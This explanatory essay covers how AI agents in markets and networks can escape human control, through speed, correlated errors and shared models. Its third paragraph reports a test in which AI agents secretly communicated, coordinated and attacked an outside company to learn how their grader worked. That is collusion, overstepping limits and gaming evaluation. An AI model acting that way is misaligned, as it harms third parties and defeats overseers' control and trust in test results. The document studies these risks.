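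In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework commissioned by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tiers by who could step in when something goes wrong. In the first, a single organisation, such as an insurer processing claims, runs all the agents and can change or stop any of them. In the second, agents from different firms meet in a shared marketplace with agreed rules, but no firm can control another's agents. The third is the open internet, where there is no common authority and an agent may deal with others whose owners are unknown. At each successive tier, the organisation that deployed an agent can apply fewer of the remedies itself.

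This adds to the older theories. The advice from research on high-reliability organisations assumes a single organisation that can follow it, and the designers Leveson and colleagues describe can loosen the coupling only in a system they design. Agents can also create new connections while they work, so May's C can rise after the design is finished.

That happened in July 2026 during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a service they all used, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company outside the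 test, apparently to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received tasks that an error had made impossible.

No person planned this, but it was more organised than a normal accident. Agents gave one another tasks, and some risked failing their own to gather information for the group. Together they reached results that none could have reached alone. Neither Perrow's theory nor May's equation includes parts that cooperate on purpose. But OpenAI's design did contain the kind of flaw Perrow described, because the agents were connected in a way that wasn't part of the test.

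The first messages appeared on 8 July and the attack began on 11 July, so anyone reading the messages would have had days to intervene. Speed was therefore not the main problem, and in this respect the incident resembles Wiener's bottle factory more than Knight's 45 minutes. Wijk and colleagues warn that their account is incomplete. The records were so long that the team left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report.

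### Bots that helped people coordinate

Unplanned effects can also be useful. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people to play a game in networks of 20. Each player chose one of three colours, and the group won if no two neighbours had the same colour. Players could see only their neighbours, had five minutes, and earned more the sooner the whole group succeeded. Groups often got stuck when some neighbours still shared a colour but no player could improve matters by changing colour alone.

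In some games the researchers replaced three of the people with simple programs, or bots. Some bots always chose the colour that caused the fewest conflicts with their neighbours. Others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time and otherwise followed the same rule. The researchers placed the bots in positions with many neighbours, positions with few neighbours, or positions chosen at random.

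Adding slightly random bots to groups of people made the result more predictable. Groups of people alone solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. With bots that were 10% random and had the most neighbours, groups solved 17 of 20, and the median time fell to 103.1 seconds. The improvement extended to pairs of people with no direct link to a bot. The bots had no information about the network beyond their neighbours, yet they helped about as much as fixing three players' colours according to a known solution.

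No other combination clearly helped. Well-connected bots with no randomness reduced the number of conflicts but made people more likely to get stuck, while those with 30% randomness unsettled the whole group. The researchers tried nine combinations, so the chance that at least one would look this good by luck was roughly one in eight. But a test across all the conditions found a difference, and the successful bots did about equally well in a separate experiment with 340 people who knew they were playing with bots.

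In a later study, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people play a game in which each player could contribute to a common good or keep the benefit. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in people's choice of partners and so changed who was connected to whom.

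These bots had advantages that agents on the open internet lack. The researchers chose the bots' rules and positions, ran the game many times to see which version worked, and kept the bots from acting outside it. A company that releases an agent into a market cannot choose the agent's neighbours or rerun the market with a different amount of randomness.

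## Speed: events faster than human intervention

People who want to stop an AI agent in a market may have very little time, depending on how fast the damage grows. If a fault doubles its damage every minute, a supervisor who takes ten minutes to respond faces about a thousand times the original damage, while a cut-off that responds within a minute faces at most twice as much. Wiener warned that people lose control when a disturbance is faster than their correction. A correction that is also fast can restore control, as it does for the plasma in a fusion reactor.

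### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within one afternoon. The fall briefly wiped out nearly a trillion dollars (Wang and Saxena, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026). Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures trading, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

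Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, described heavy trading and large price swings all day as bad economic news arrived from Europe (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). By mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. Then one institutional investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion.

These contracts, called E-minis, rise and fall with an index of large American companies. The investor was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It chose to use a program rather than sell them as a single block, ask a broker to manage the sale, or manage the sale itself. The program offered 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and sold the investor's contracts within 20 minutes.

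The rule looks cautious, because it keeps the investor to a small share of trading. But trading volume measures how often contracts change hands, which may have little to do with how many people want to keep them. Suppose other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands h times before the minute is over. Total volume V then settles where

V = 20,000 + h × 0.09V.

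If each contract changes hands once, volume settles at about 22,000 a minute and the program sells about 2,000 a minute. If fast traders resell each contract until it has changed hands eight times, volume settles at about 71,000 and the program sells about 6,400, even though there are no new buyers. Above about 11 changes of hands, volume never settles and the program keeps selling faster. The figures are invented, but they show how a program can respond to trading caused by its own sales as if it were new demand.

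The trouble soon spread beyond futures. Chilton says that arbitragers, who profit from price differences between markets, moved to other exchanges, and that disruption was widespread within minutes. ForexLive (2010) reports that for more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange sent out quotes in 1,665 securities with delays of 5 to 20 seconds or more. Anyone who traded on those quotes was reacting to out-of-date information, like the shower valve with the distant sensor. According to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, important participants withdrew, and with so few orders left, some securities traded at absurd prices. An automatic pause of a few seconds in the futures market interrupted the selling, and prices then rose again.

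Many people blamed high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied transactions in the futures market and found that these firms did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, which is evidence against the idea that they started the crash. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, cite the same study but judge the firms more harshly, writing that even these simple programs contributed by withdrawing liquidity (the ease with which people can trade without moving the price) at the same time. Both descriptions may be fair, because a firm that always resells within seconds can trade as usual and still leave no one in the market willing to hold what the big seller is selling.

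Twenty minutes was long enough for a person to stop the sale. But the program, like Wiener's bottle factory, had no stop signal. It did not take price into account, so even a steep fall could not slow it down. Speed mattered more once the selling had spread beyond one firm and nobody could switch everything off. The selling program followed a fixed rule, so none of this required AI as people now use the word.

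Danielsson and Uthemann cite Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), who found that automated trading generally improves liquidity under normal conditions, which makes trading cheaper for everyone else. They also cite Brogaard and colleagues (2018), who found that high-frequency firms struggle to keep offering to buy and sell when several assets suffer shocks at once. An investor who judged the market by its average day would therefore overestimate how easily she could sell during such shocks. More capable AI might help by hedging its risks better and so staying in the market longer, but it might also learn to exploit the weaknesses of other programs when they are under stress.

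### A model of a run

Danielsson and Uthemann use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to ask how AI would change a financial crisis. Each investor in their model chooses to stay or to run, which means selling assets or withdrawing money. Staying costs c whether or not there is a crisis, and brings in b only if there is none. Running yields 0 either way. A crisis occurs when the share of investors who run exceeds θ, the system's resilience.

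Nobody knows θ exactly, and each investor has a slightly different estimate. Consider an investor whose estimate leaves her undecided. She can't tell how many others will run, and in this type of model she treats every share from none to all as equally likely. If the system can survive the exit of 40% of investors, she sees a 40% chance that it will survive. More generally her chance of collecting b is θ, so staying is worth its cost only if θ × b is more than c. The tipping point is

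θ* = c/b.

With c/b = 0.5, a system that can survive the exit of 60% of its investors does not suffer a run, but one that can survive the exit of only 40% does, even though it would have been safe if everyone had stayed.

First, AI gives investors better estimates. The tipping point does not move, because c/b does not depend on their accuracy, but the change from calm to crisis becomes more abrupt. Suppose estimates are wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. Nobody runs while resilience is above 0.6, a quarter of investors run at 0.55, and everyone has run by 0.4. If AI cuts the largest error to 0.01, nobody runs at 0.51 and everyone runs at 0.49.

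Better estimates of resilience help investors, because fewer of them flee a sound system by mistake. But they also deprive the regulator of a warning. When estimates were poor, she could watch early departures increase as resilience fell from 0.6 to 0.4. Now, unless she can measure resilience as well as investors can, she sees nothing until almost all of them leave at once.

AI may also lead investors to rely more on the same information. When a public signal is precise enough relative to investors' private information, the model no longer has a single tipping point. Over a range of conditions, either a run or calm is possible, depending on what investors expect of one another. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to move markets in this direction because they share data, methods and designs. This mechanism supports the second premise of the argument against AI, because even someone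 who knew θ could not predict whether a run would happen.

However, the first two mechanisms have opposite effects, because better private estimates make a single tipping point more likely and better shared signals make it less likely. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI improves shared signals more than private estimates. This assumption is plausible where banks buy their data from the same few vendors, but a bank with a good model of its own private records would be an exception.

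The third mechanism is speed. People who decide to run succeed only with probability p, because they are slow and the price moves against them. AI investors always get out. Someone who fails to get out is in the same position as if she had stayed. If AI investors make up a share m of the total, the tipping point becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − m)p + m].

The term in square brackets is the largest share of investors who could get out if everyone tried. With no AI and p = 0.6, that share is 60%. The undecided investor then treats every exit share from 0 to 60% as equally likely, so a system that can survive the exit of 30% has an even chance of surviving. If c/b = 0.5, that chance is just enough to make staying worthwhile. As AI investors replace people, more investors can leave, so a system needs more resilience to avoid a mass exit.

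| AI share of investors (m) | Tipping point if people get out 60% of the time | Tipping point if people get out 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| Half | 0.40 | 0.488 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |

According to the middle column, a system that could survive losing 35% of its investors remains stable if all of them are human and collapses if half are AI, even though its finances are the same.

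### How far to trust the model

The right-hand column of the table shows that the effect of replacing people with AI depends heavily on the gap between people and machines. If people already get out 95% of the time, replacing all of them with AI hardly moves the tipping point. Investors who trade through ordinary software may already be close to that rate. In their case, earlier automation would have done most of the harm, and AI would add little.

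The model also doesn't represent the passage of time. Danielsson and Uthemann describe investors racing to leave first, since the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. In the formula, though, speed only improves an investor's chance of getting out. Nobody in the model moves first, watches the others or changes her mind. The paper claims that a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the formula. The same is true of the prediction that AI will calm markets from day to day and make extreme events worse, because the model covers only a single shock and no ordinary days.

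The tipping point depends on investors' aims as well as their speed. The table assumes that AI and human investors have the same ratio of c to b, but the paper's appendix lets the ratios differ. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for people and only 0.2 for AI investors, perhaps because their owners have told them to hold on through short panics. If half of the investors are AI and people get out 60% of the time, the tipping point is 0.25, lower than the 0.30 with no AI at all. If the owners had told them to avoid losses above all else, the tipping point would rise instead. The model also leaves out buyers, and a fast AI investor that spotted a bargain could end a panic sooner than a person would.

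Nobody has fitted the model to data, so 0.30 and 0.50 illustrate a direction and are not estimates for any real market. Today m is probably low for the decisions that matter most. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Small investors may be moving faster. Wang and Saxena cite the American broker Robinhood's figure of more than 150,000 accounts on which AI agents trade.

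### What central bankers fear

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech on agentic trading that trading firms so far mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*). She said that agents could amplify price swings in a crisis if they responded in similar ways to the same triggers. She thought that having a person approve everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic, and asked whether markets needed something like a kill switch for faulty AI models. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, saw the speech as a possible break from the Bank's years of insisting that its existing rules were enough.

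In November the warnings became more frequent. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which the committee published two weeks later, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. The consequences it describes concern cyberattacks, operational breakdowns and dependence on the same technology providers, rather than trading. But the committee also examined how agents at different institutions might amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

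Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned about the speed of AI agents in a speech in Milan on 16 November, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). Until now a bank's customers have had to order each transfer themselves, but an AI agent could notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or signs of trouble at the bank, and move the money at once. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), Barr said that if many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before the bank could manage its cash or regulators could step in.

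This is the third mechanism in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, applied to ordinary savers. It may matter more for them than for professional traders. A saver who has to hear the news, worry about it and log in to her account is much slower than a trading desk, so an agent would speed her up more than it would the desk.

Barr's evidence was narrower. Large banks had told the Federal Reserve that AI agents were already trying to act on customers' accounts, and the banks could not check whether the customers had agreed. He did not name the banks or say how many incidents there had been. He asked for strict authentication, explicit consent to each action and technical limits on what an agent can do. Barr was speaking for himself, and he said he was optimistic about AI in the long run.

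In the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report*, published three days before the speech, 87% of the people consulted named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. CNA reports that they pointed to cyberattacks, AI companies' complicated financing, and the chance that disappointing AI earnings would lower share prices in general. A bank would be exposed to all three even if it had never used an AI agent. The survey shows that worry about AI is widespread in finance, but it is poor evidence that people there expect AI systems to act too fast for humans to intervene.

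### Halts and limits

A trading halt suspends trading when a price moves too far too fast. It works whatever has gone wrong, and people can do without trading for a few minutes. During the pause, they can check whether the news is true and their programs are working. Machines are well suited to starting a halt because the rule is simple and must be applied quickly, while people are better at deciding what to do once trading has stopped.

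In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, if a trading halt limited AI investors to the human success rate of 60%, the tipping point would return to 0.30, whatever share of investors were AI. But investors who fear that a halt will trap them have more to lose by staying. If that fear raised c/b from 0.5 to 0.7, the tipping point would be 0.42, slightly worse than if half the investors were AI and there were no halt. A halt therefore works best when investors expect it to be short and trust that they can trade again afterwards.

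Danielsson and Uthemann accept that trading halts have contained the volatility caused by high-frequency trading. They doubt that fixed rules will work as well against AI systems that can foresee a halt and work around it, for example by selling related assets in another market. They give no example of this happening, but even a fairly simple program could learn from past crashes that trading stops after a certain fall in prices, which would give it a reason to sell just before that point.

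Wang and Saxena tested trading halts against LLM traders in September 2026. They gave three LLMs shares in a company and showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything. They did the same when they read the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market and added hundreds of agents that made the same decisions as the LLMs.

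With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one cycle of decisions. The rule that American exchanges use to pause trading in large stocks never took effect in 300 such runs. A second test used a price fall on the scale of 2010 instead of fake news. Agents whose LLM sold when prices dropped deepened that fall from 9.2% to 17.3%.

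Two other controls removed both effects. One was an automatic halt that froze an agent's orders without waiting for the LLM to respond, and the other was a hard limit on losses, enforced by software outside the LLM. Both worked in all 15 variations of the set-up that Wang and Saxena tried. They applied directly to each agent, whereas the exchange's pause was triggered only by a change in the market price, by which time the agents may already have sold.

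The simulation shows that the danger is possible and suggests what might prevent it, but does not show how likely it is. It copied the decisions of three LLMs across hundreds of agents, whereas real investors use many models and give them different instructions. The crash also depends on how much of the market the 400 agents make up. The missing controls are easier to confirm. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for LLM trading agents, and none described a halt that bypassed the LLM. Seven came with code, but none of it enforced a limit on losses or position size independently of the LLM. These are academic designs. A firm that used one would have to add the controls that market rules require and, unlike Knight, make sure those controls could stop trading.

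A limit on positions works without any forecast, like the spending cap in the beer game. An agent that may hold at most $10,000 of a share can dump at most $10,000 of it, whatever it has read. Limits on losses need more thought, because one that freezes the agent keeps its shares off the market, while one that makes the agent sell everything adds to the selling just when prices are falling. If thousands of agents had to sell everything at the same level of loss, their limits could turn a dip into a crash.

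### Faster authorities

Danielsson and Uthemann want regulators and central banks to use their own AI. A regulator's AI system would directly query banks' systems about how they would respond to a planned measure, combine the answers, send back the result and repeat the process until the answers stopped changing. The Bank of England has already run an exercise of this kind with people, but AI could go through more rounds much faster. Breeden said the Bank is also experimenting with simulations to find out which features of AI agents lead them to follow one another.

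The answers would be useful only if they matched how the banks' systems behaved in a crisis. A bank has little reason to reveal that it would be the first to sell. Even if the bank did not intend to mislead, its system's answer could prove wrong because the bank had since changed the system's instructions or because the crisis was unlike anything in its data. Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that authorities will build such systems themselves, given the cost, and expect them to rely on partnerships with private firms. A regulator might then have to buy the tools it uses for supervision from the industry it supervises.

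Their other main proposal is for central banks to lend or buy automatically once prices fall by a set amount. Central banks now prefer to decide case by case, which may take too long if a run lasts minutes. An automatic facility could also work without being used. If AI investors know the central bank will step in after a fall of 10%, a plan that pays off only after a fall of 20% is no longer worth trying.

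That benefit depends on announcing the rule in advance, but banks that are sure of a rescue can borrow more and keep less cash, which makes the next shock more dangerous. A facility that acts before anyone has checked the facts could also spend public money in response to a fake headline. A short halt before the money goes out would give officials time to check, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that made the facility attractive.

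## Similarity: many AI systems making the same mistake

The crash in Wang and Saxena's simulated market happened because hundreds of agents reacted to the fake headline in the same way, and speed made it hard to stop. If half of the agents had bought instead, most of the orders would have matched and the price would have moved far less. Statisticians call such mistakes correlated errors, because several decision-makers make them at the same time and in the same direction.

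### When errors cancel

Suppose a hundred people measure a room's temperature with thermometers and average the readings. If each thermometer is wrong by a random amount, the high and low errors mostly cancel out, and the average is close to the truth. But if the factory printed every scale one degree too low, the average is also one degree too low, and adding more thermometers doesn't correct it.

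Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply a formula for this to LLMs. Let v be the variance of one model's error, which measures its typical size squared, and let N be the number of models. Let r be the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Then

variance of the average = (1 − r)v/N + rv.

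To derive the formula, we square the sum of the N errors. This gives N squared errors, which average v, and N(N − 1) products of two different models' errors, which average rv. We then divide by N² and rearrange. The first term of the formula shrinks as N grows, but the second does not depend on N, so adding models cannot bring the total below it.

In Ross and colleagues' tests of LLM traders, v was 0.021 and rv was 0.010, so r was about 0.48.

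| Number of models | Variance of the average | Variance if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| No limit | 0.0100 | 0 |

Any number of these models, however large, is worth about two independent ones.

Correlated errors also weaken a popular safeguard, having one AI system check another. Suppose each system misjudges one case in ten. If their errors are independent, both misjudge the same case once in 100 cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.48, this happens about five times in 100, so the checker misses about half of the other system's errors.

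### Whether better models are more alike

Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between the price and the asset's true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's decisions that a simple response to the price gap could explain, then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models. The better the two models in a pair did on general tests of ability, the more closely their remainders matched. Coming from the same company made no significant difference, so a bank that buys from several suppliers may get less variety than it expects.

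The 21 results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each model appears in six pairs and one unusual model could affect all six. Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that the remainder is not always a mistake. If two good models both respond sensibly to the analysts' opinions, their decisions will match for a good reason. The experiment also shows only that r rises with ability, which isn't enough to show that the risk rises too. The floor is rv, so if a more capable model had twice the correlation and half the variance, the floor would stay the same.

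Questions with known answers provide better evidence that models share real mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 LLMs. When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Ross and colleagues' summary.

### When the shared information is true, and when it is false

Agreement between AI systems can be useful. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each market mixed traders running on one LLM with "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The LLM traders saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. For all three LLMs tested, the price stayed closer to the true value in markets with a larger share of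 LLM traders.

When every trader was an LLM, the average pricing error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that scored higher on a general test of ability had larger errors. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given price gap. Large orders corrected prices well here because the information was fresh and nearly right.

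In the third experiment, the LLM traders also read eight comments on the market in every round. Vague comments that pointed in different directions did no harm. In the other version, all eight comments falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower one. When the true value rose from 100 to 120, a trader who believed the comments would have estimated it at 92 to 96 and sold at 100 instead of buying. With these false comments, the pricing error grew with the LLMs' share of the market, reaching five to seven times the error in a market of only noise traders. Every LLM order pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were vague, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did when the comments were false.

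These results come from one asset, with five runs of each set-up in the second experiment and three in the third. The comparison with noise traders also favours the LLM traders in the second experiment, because they have seen the true value while noise traders trade at random. It disadvantages them in the third, because noise traders read nothing and so cannot be misled. Human traders might also have sold after reading eight unanimous comments. The third experiment therefore shows that false information can turn LLM traders from steadying the market to disrupting it, but not that they are easier to fool than people.

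Ross and colleagues also show that dissimilar models can make the same mistakes. They distinguish correlation caused by a shared model from correlation caused by shared circumstances, such as the same news. Mixing models from different families reduces only the first kind.

### When each trader knows something different

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, using four LLMs in their place. The traded asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores her own signal to follow the others is herding, which can push the asset's price far from its true value.

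The LLMs acted on their own signals more often than the professionals did: in 61% of decisions compared with 46% in one version of the game, and in 97% compared with 51% in another. The professionals traded the same way regardless of their signal in 19% of decisions in the first version and 12% in the second, compared with 9% and 0% for the LLMs. Even in those 9% of decisions, the LLMs traded against the crowd.

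This independence was partly a mistake. Suppose the first two traders buy. Both probably had good signals, so the price rises to about 84. A third trader should now value the asset at 70 after a bad signal and 93 after a good one. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, the LLMs ignored the earlier trades and valued the asset at 30 after a bad signal or 70 after a good one. At a price of 84, a trader who reasons like this sells either way. But ignoring earlier trades can help the market as a whole, because traders who act on their own signals keep adding new information to the price. It doesn't protect the market when everyone has the same false information, as in Ross and colleagues' third experiment.

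Instructions can also lead LLMs to herd. In one version of the game, following the crowd is often the most profitable choice. When Hansen and Lee told the LLMs each time this was the case, the LLMs herded in 47% of decisions, up from none, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A trading firm would have good reason to give its agents similar advice.

When Hansen and Lee changed the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade every time, even though the instructions explained the colours. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not have this problem. If every trader had used the older model, they would all have been wrong together, and nobody could have predicted this from a test with the usual colours. This is a clear example of the danger of everyone using the same model, although Hansen and Lee did not set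 out to study it.

### Learning the same lesson

Traders can also make the same mistake because they learn in the same way. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. If too many leave, the fund may fail, as in the run model. Some of the investors were LLMs, and others used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the reward from each choice and updates the estimate after every attempt. Trading firms commonly use methods of this type.

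The Q-learning investors coordinated almost perfectly on the wrong choice, all withdrawing even when the fund was sound. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. Suppose staying invested pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, for an average of 1.8, while withdrawing always pays 1. An investor starts with the correct estimate of 1.8 and moves it halfway towards each new result. A single failure cuts the estimate to 0.9, so withdrawing looks better. Once she always withdraws, she never finds out that staying would have paid more. All the investors end up making this mistake independently.

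The LLM investors never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund was neither strong nor hopeless, some withdrew and others stayed, even though they were copies of the same model with the same instructions. In this middle range a run is possible but not certain, as can be the case in the run model, and the instructions didn't indicate whether to expect one. When Anand and colleagues gave each LLM its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the LLMs' expectations became more alike and they made the same choice.

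Copies of the same software can therefore behave differently, and changing the information they receive can make them behave more alike. A regulator who only counted how many investors used the same LLM could badly misjudge the risk of a run.

### Markets with one model and markets with several

Using several models is the obvious protection against a shared flaw. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found that it can also make a market harder to predict. In their simulation, six traders forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The forecasts themselves set the price:

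price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05.

Here 3 is the asset's regular dividend, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The asset is worth 60, and if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. But if everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so an overly optimistic forecast turns out to be nearly correct. In an earlier experiment, human groups formed a bubble in five out of six such markets.

Saxena and colleagues first filled each market with copies of a single LLM. Of the 15 LLMs they tried, 14 each formed a bubble in every run or in none. This made the markets predictable, but four models produced a bubble every time. Gemini 3 Flash always kept the price at exactly 60.

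They then built a market from six different models, two that always formed bubbles when alone and four that never did. A bubble formed in 26 of 50 runs, although the runs differed only in the random element of the models' answers. In six of those 26 runs, the bubble came after a fairly calm first half.

The steadier models changed their behavior when they traded with less steady ones. When Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash trader among five that formed bubbles, it soon stopped forecasting 60 and began to predict what the others would predict. It earned more than they did and made the bubbles rise and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but more cautiously. It earned less and slowed the bubbles' rise. A firm that tested Gemini only against copies of itself would not have seen this change in its behavior.

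Saxena and colleagues tested only one market of six different models. Mixing models does not always make the outcome uncertain, since their markets with five bubble-forming traders and one other trader always formed bubbles. Some of the more advanced models also recognised the original experiment from their training data.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that LLM traders, like people, expect recent price movements to continue, and that changing their prompts could enlarge or shrink the resulting bubbles. They suggest that regulators could use prompts to calm markets. But giving every agent the same prompt would also make the agents more alike, so a badly worded prompt would mislead them all at once.

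### What variety costs

Variety seems to make some systems safer and others more erratic, depending largely on whether the parts react to one another. Suppose ten banks each use an AI fraud filter that wrongly blocks all payments on one day in 1,000. If they share a filter, all ten stop on the same day about once in three years. If they use ten independent filters, one bank or another stops about every three months, but two stop on the same day only about once in 60 years. The average number of days lost across the ten banks is the same, but customers are much better off with independent filters because they can nearly always pay through another bank. The yearly total is also easier to predict, because it is usually a few days instead of usually none and occasionally ten.

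The filters do not affect one another, but each trader in Saxena and colleagues' market responded to a price that the others had helped set. Small random differences could therefore grow into a bubble or die out. Variety among the traders made it less likely that they would all start with the same flaw, but it also made their combined behavior harder to predict.

For someone trying to keep control, that uncertainty is usually a smaller problem than a failure that hits everyone at once. She can prepare for a range of prices with trading halts and position limits, but after a shared failure there may be nobody left to take over the work. Using the same model everywhere would be better if she could be sure it was sound in all conditions, as Gemini was when it traded only with itself. But she can test it thoroughly only in ordinary conditions, and the reversed-colours case shows that a model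 can pass such tests and then fail every time.

### The same applicants rejected everywhere

Employers have used shared AI systems in hiring for years, and there a shared mistake harms individuals more than the system as a whole. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a machine learning model for each job either recommended them or didn't. A person was unlikely to read the applications of those who weren't recommended.

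The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each application had been rejected at random at that rate, about one in 6,000 people who applied for ten jobs would have been rejected from all ten. The actual figure was 4%. This is partly because 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company, so a rejection at one meant a rejection at the others. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor set of results could count against them at several firms, even if those firms used different models.

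Some applicants may fail everywhere because they are less suited to the work, and separate human recruiters might reject them too. In response, Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and the rejections looked independent. This comparison is weak because the researchers invented the applicants, who probably differed less than real people do. Bommasani and colleagues have stronger evidence from running every applicant through every pymetrics model. Each would have received at least one recommendation, so nobody was unsuitable for every job. But applicants would have had to apply for 25 jobs to bring their risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

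*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes a different objection. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. An applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm, because the best applicants drop out as other firms hire them. This is right about the number of people left over, but a shared algorithm may leave out the same people every year. The objection also depends on firms ranking applicants and working down the list. Pymetrics used a fixed pass mark, so an applicant who scored below it would still fail after others had found jobs.

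LLMs may agree with one another even more. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) asked ten LLMs from different companies to choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. It tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give better answers. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience fitted the job. It also made their choices much more alike, and the share of applicants they consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

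Much of this agreement reflects better judgement. But after post-training the models were also 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. An applicant whom one employer rejects unfairly can try another with different prejudices, but is less likely to succeed if both employers use models that share a bias.

### A failure without AI

Shared software can fail everywhere at once without any AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. More than 8 million of them crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's program uses machine learning to detect attacks, but the fault was in an ordinary configuration file.

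CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the update contained 21 fields of data, while the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked because the flaw, like Knight's old trading code, was harmless until something activated it. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to the first update that made the program look up a specific value in the twenty-first field. The program did not check whether that field existed, read memory it should not have, and crashed.

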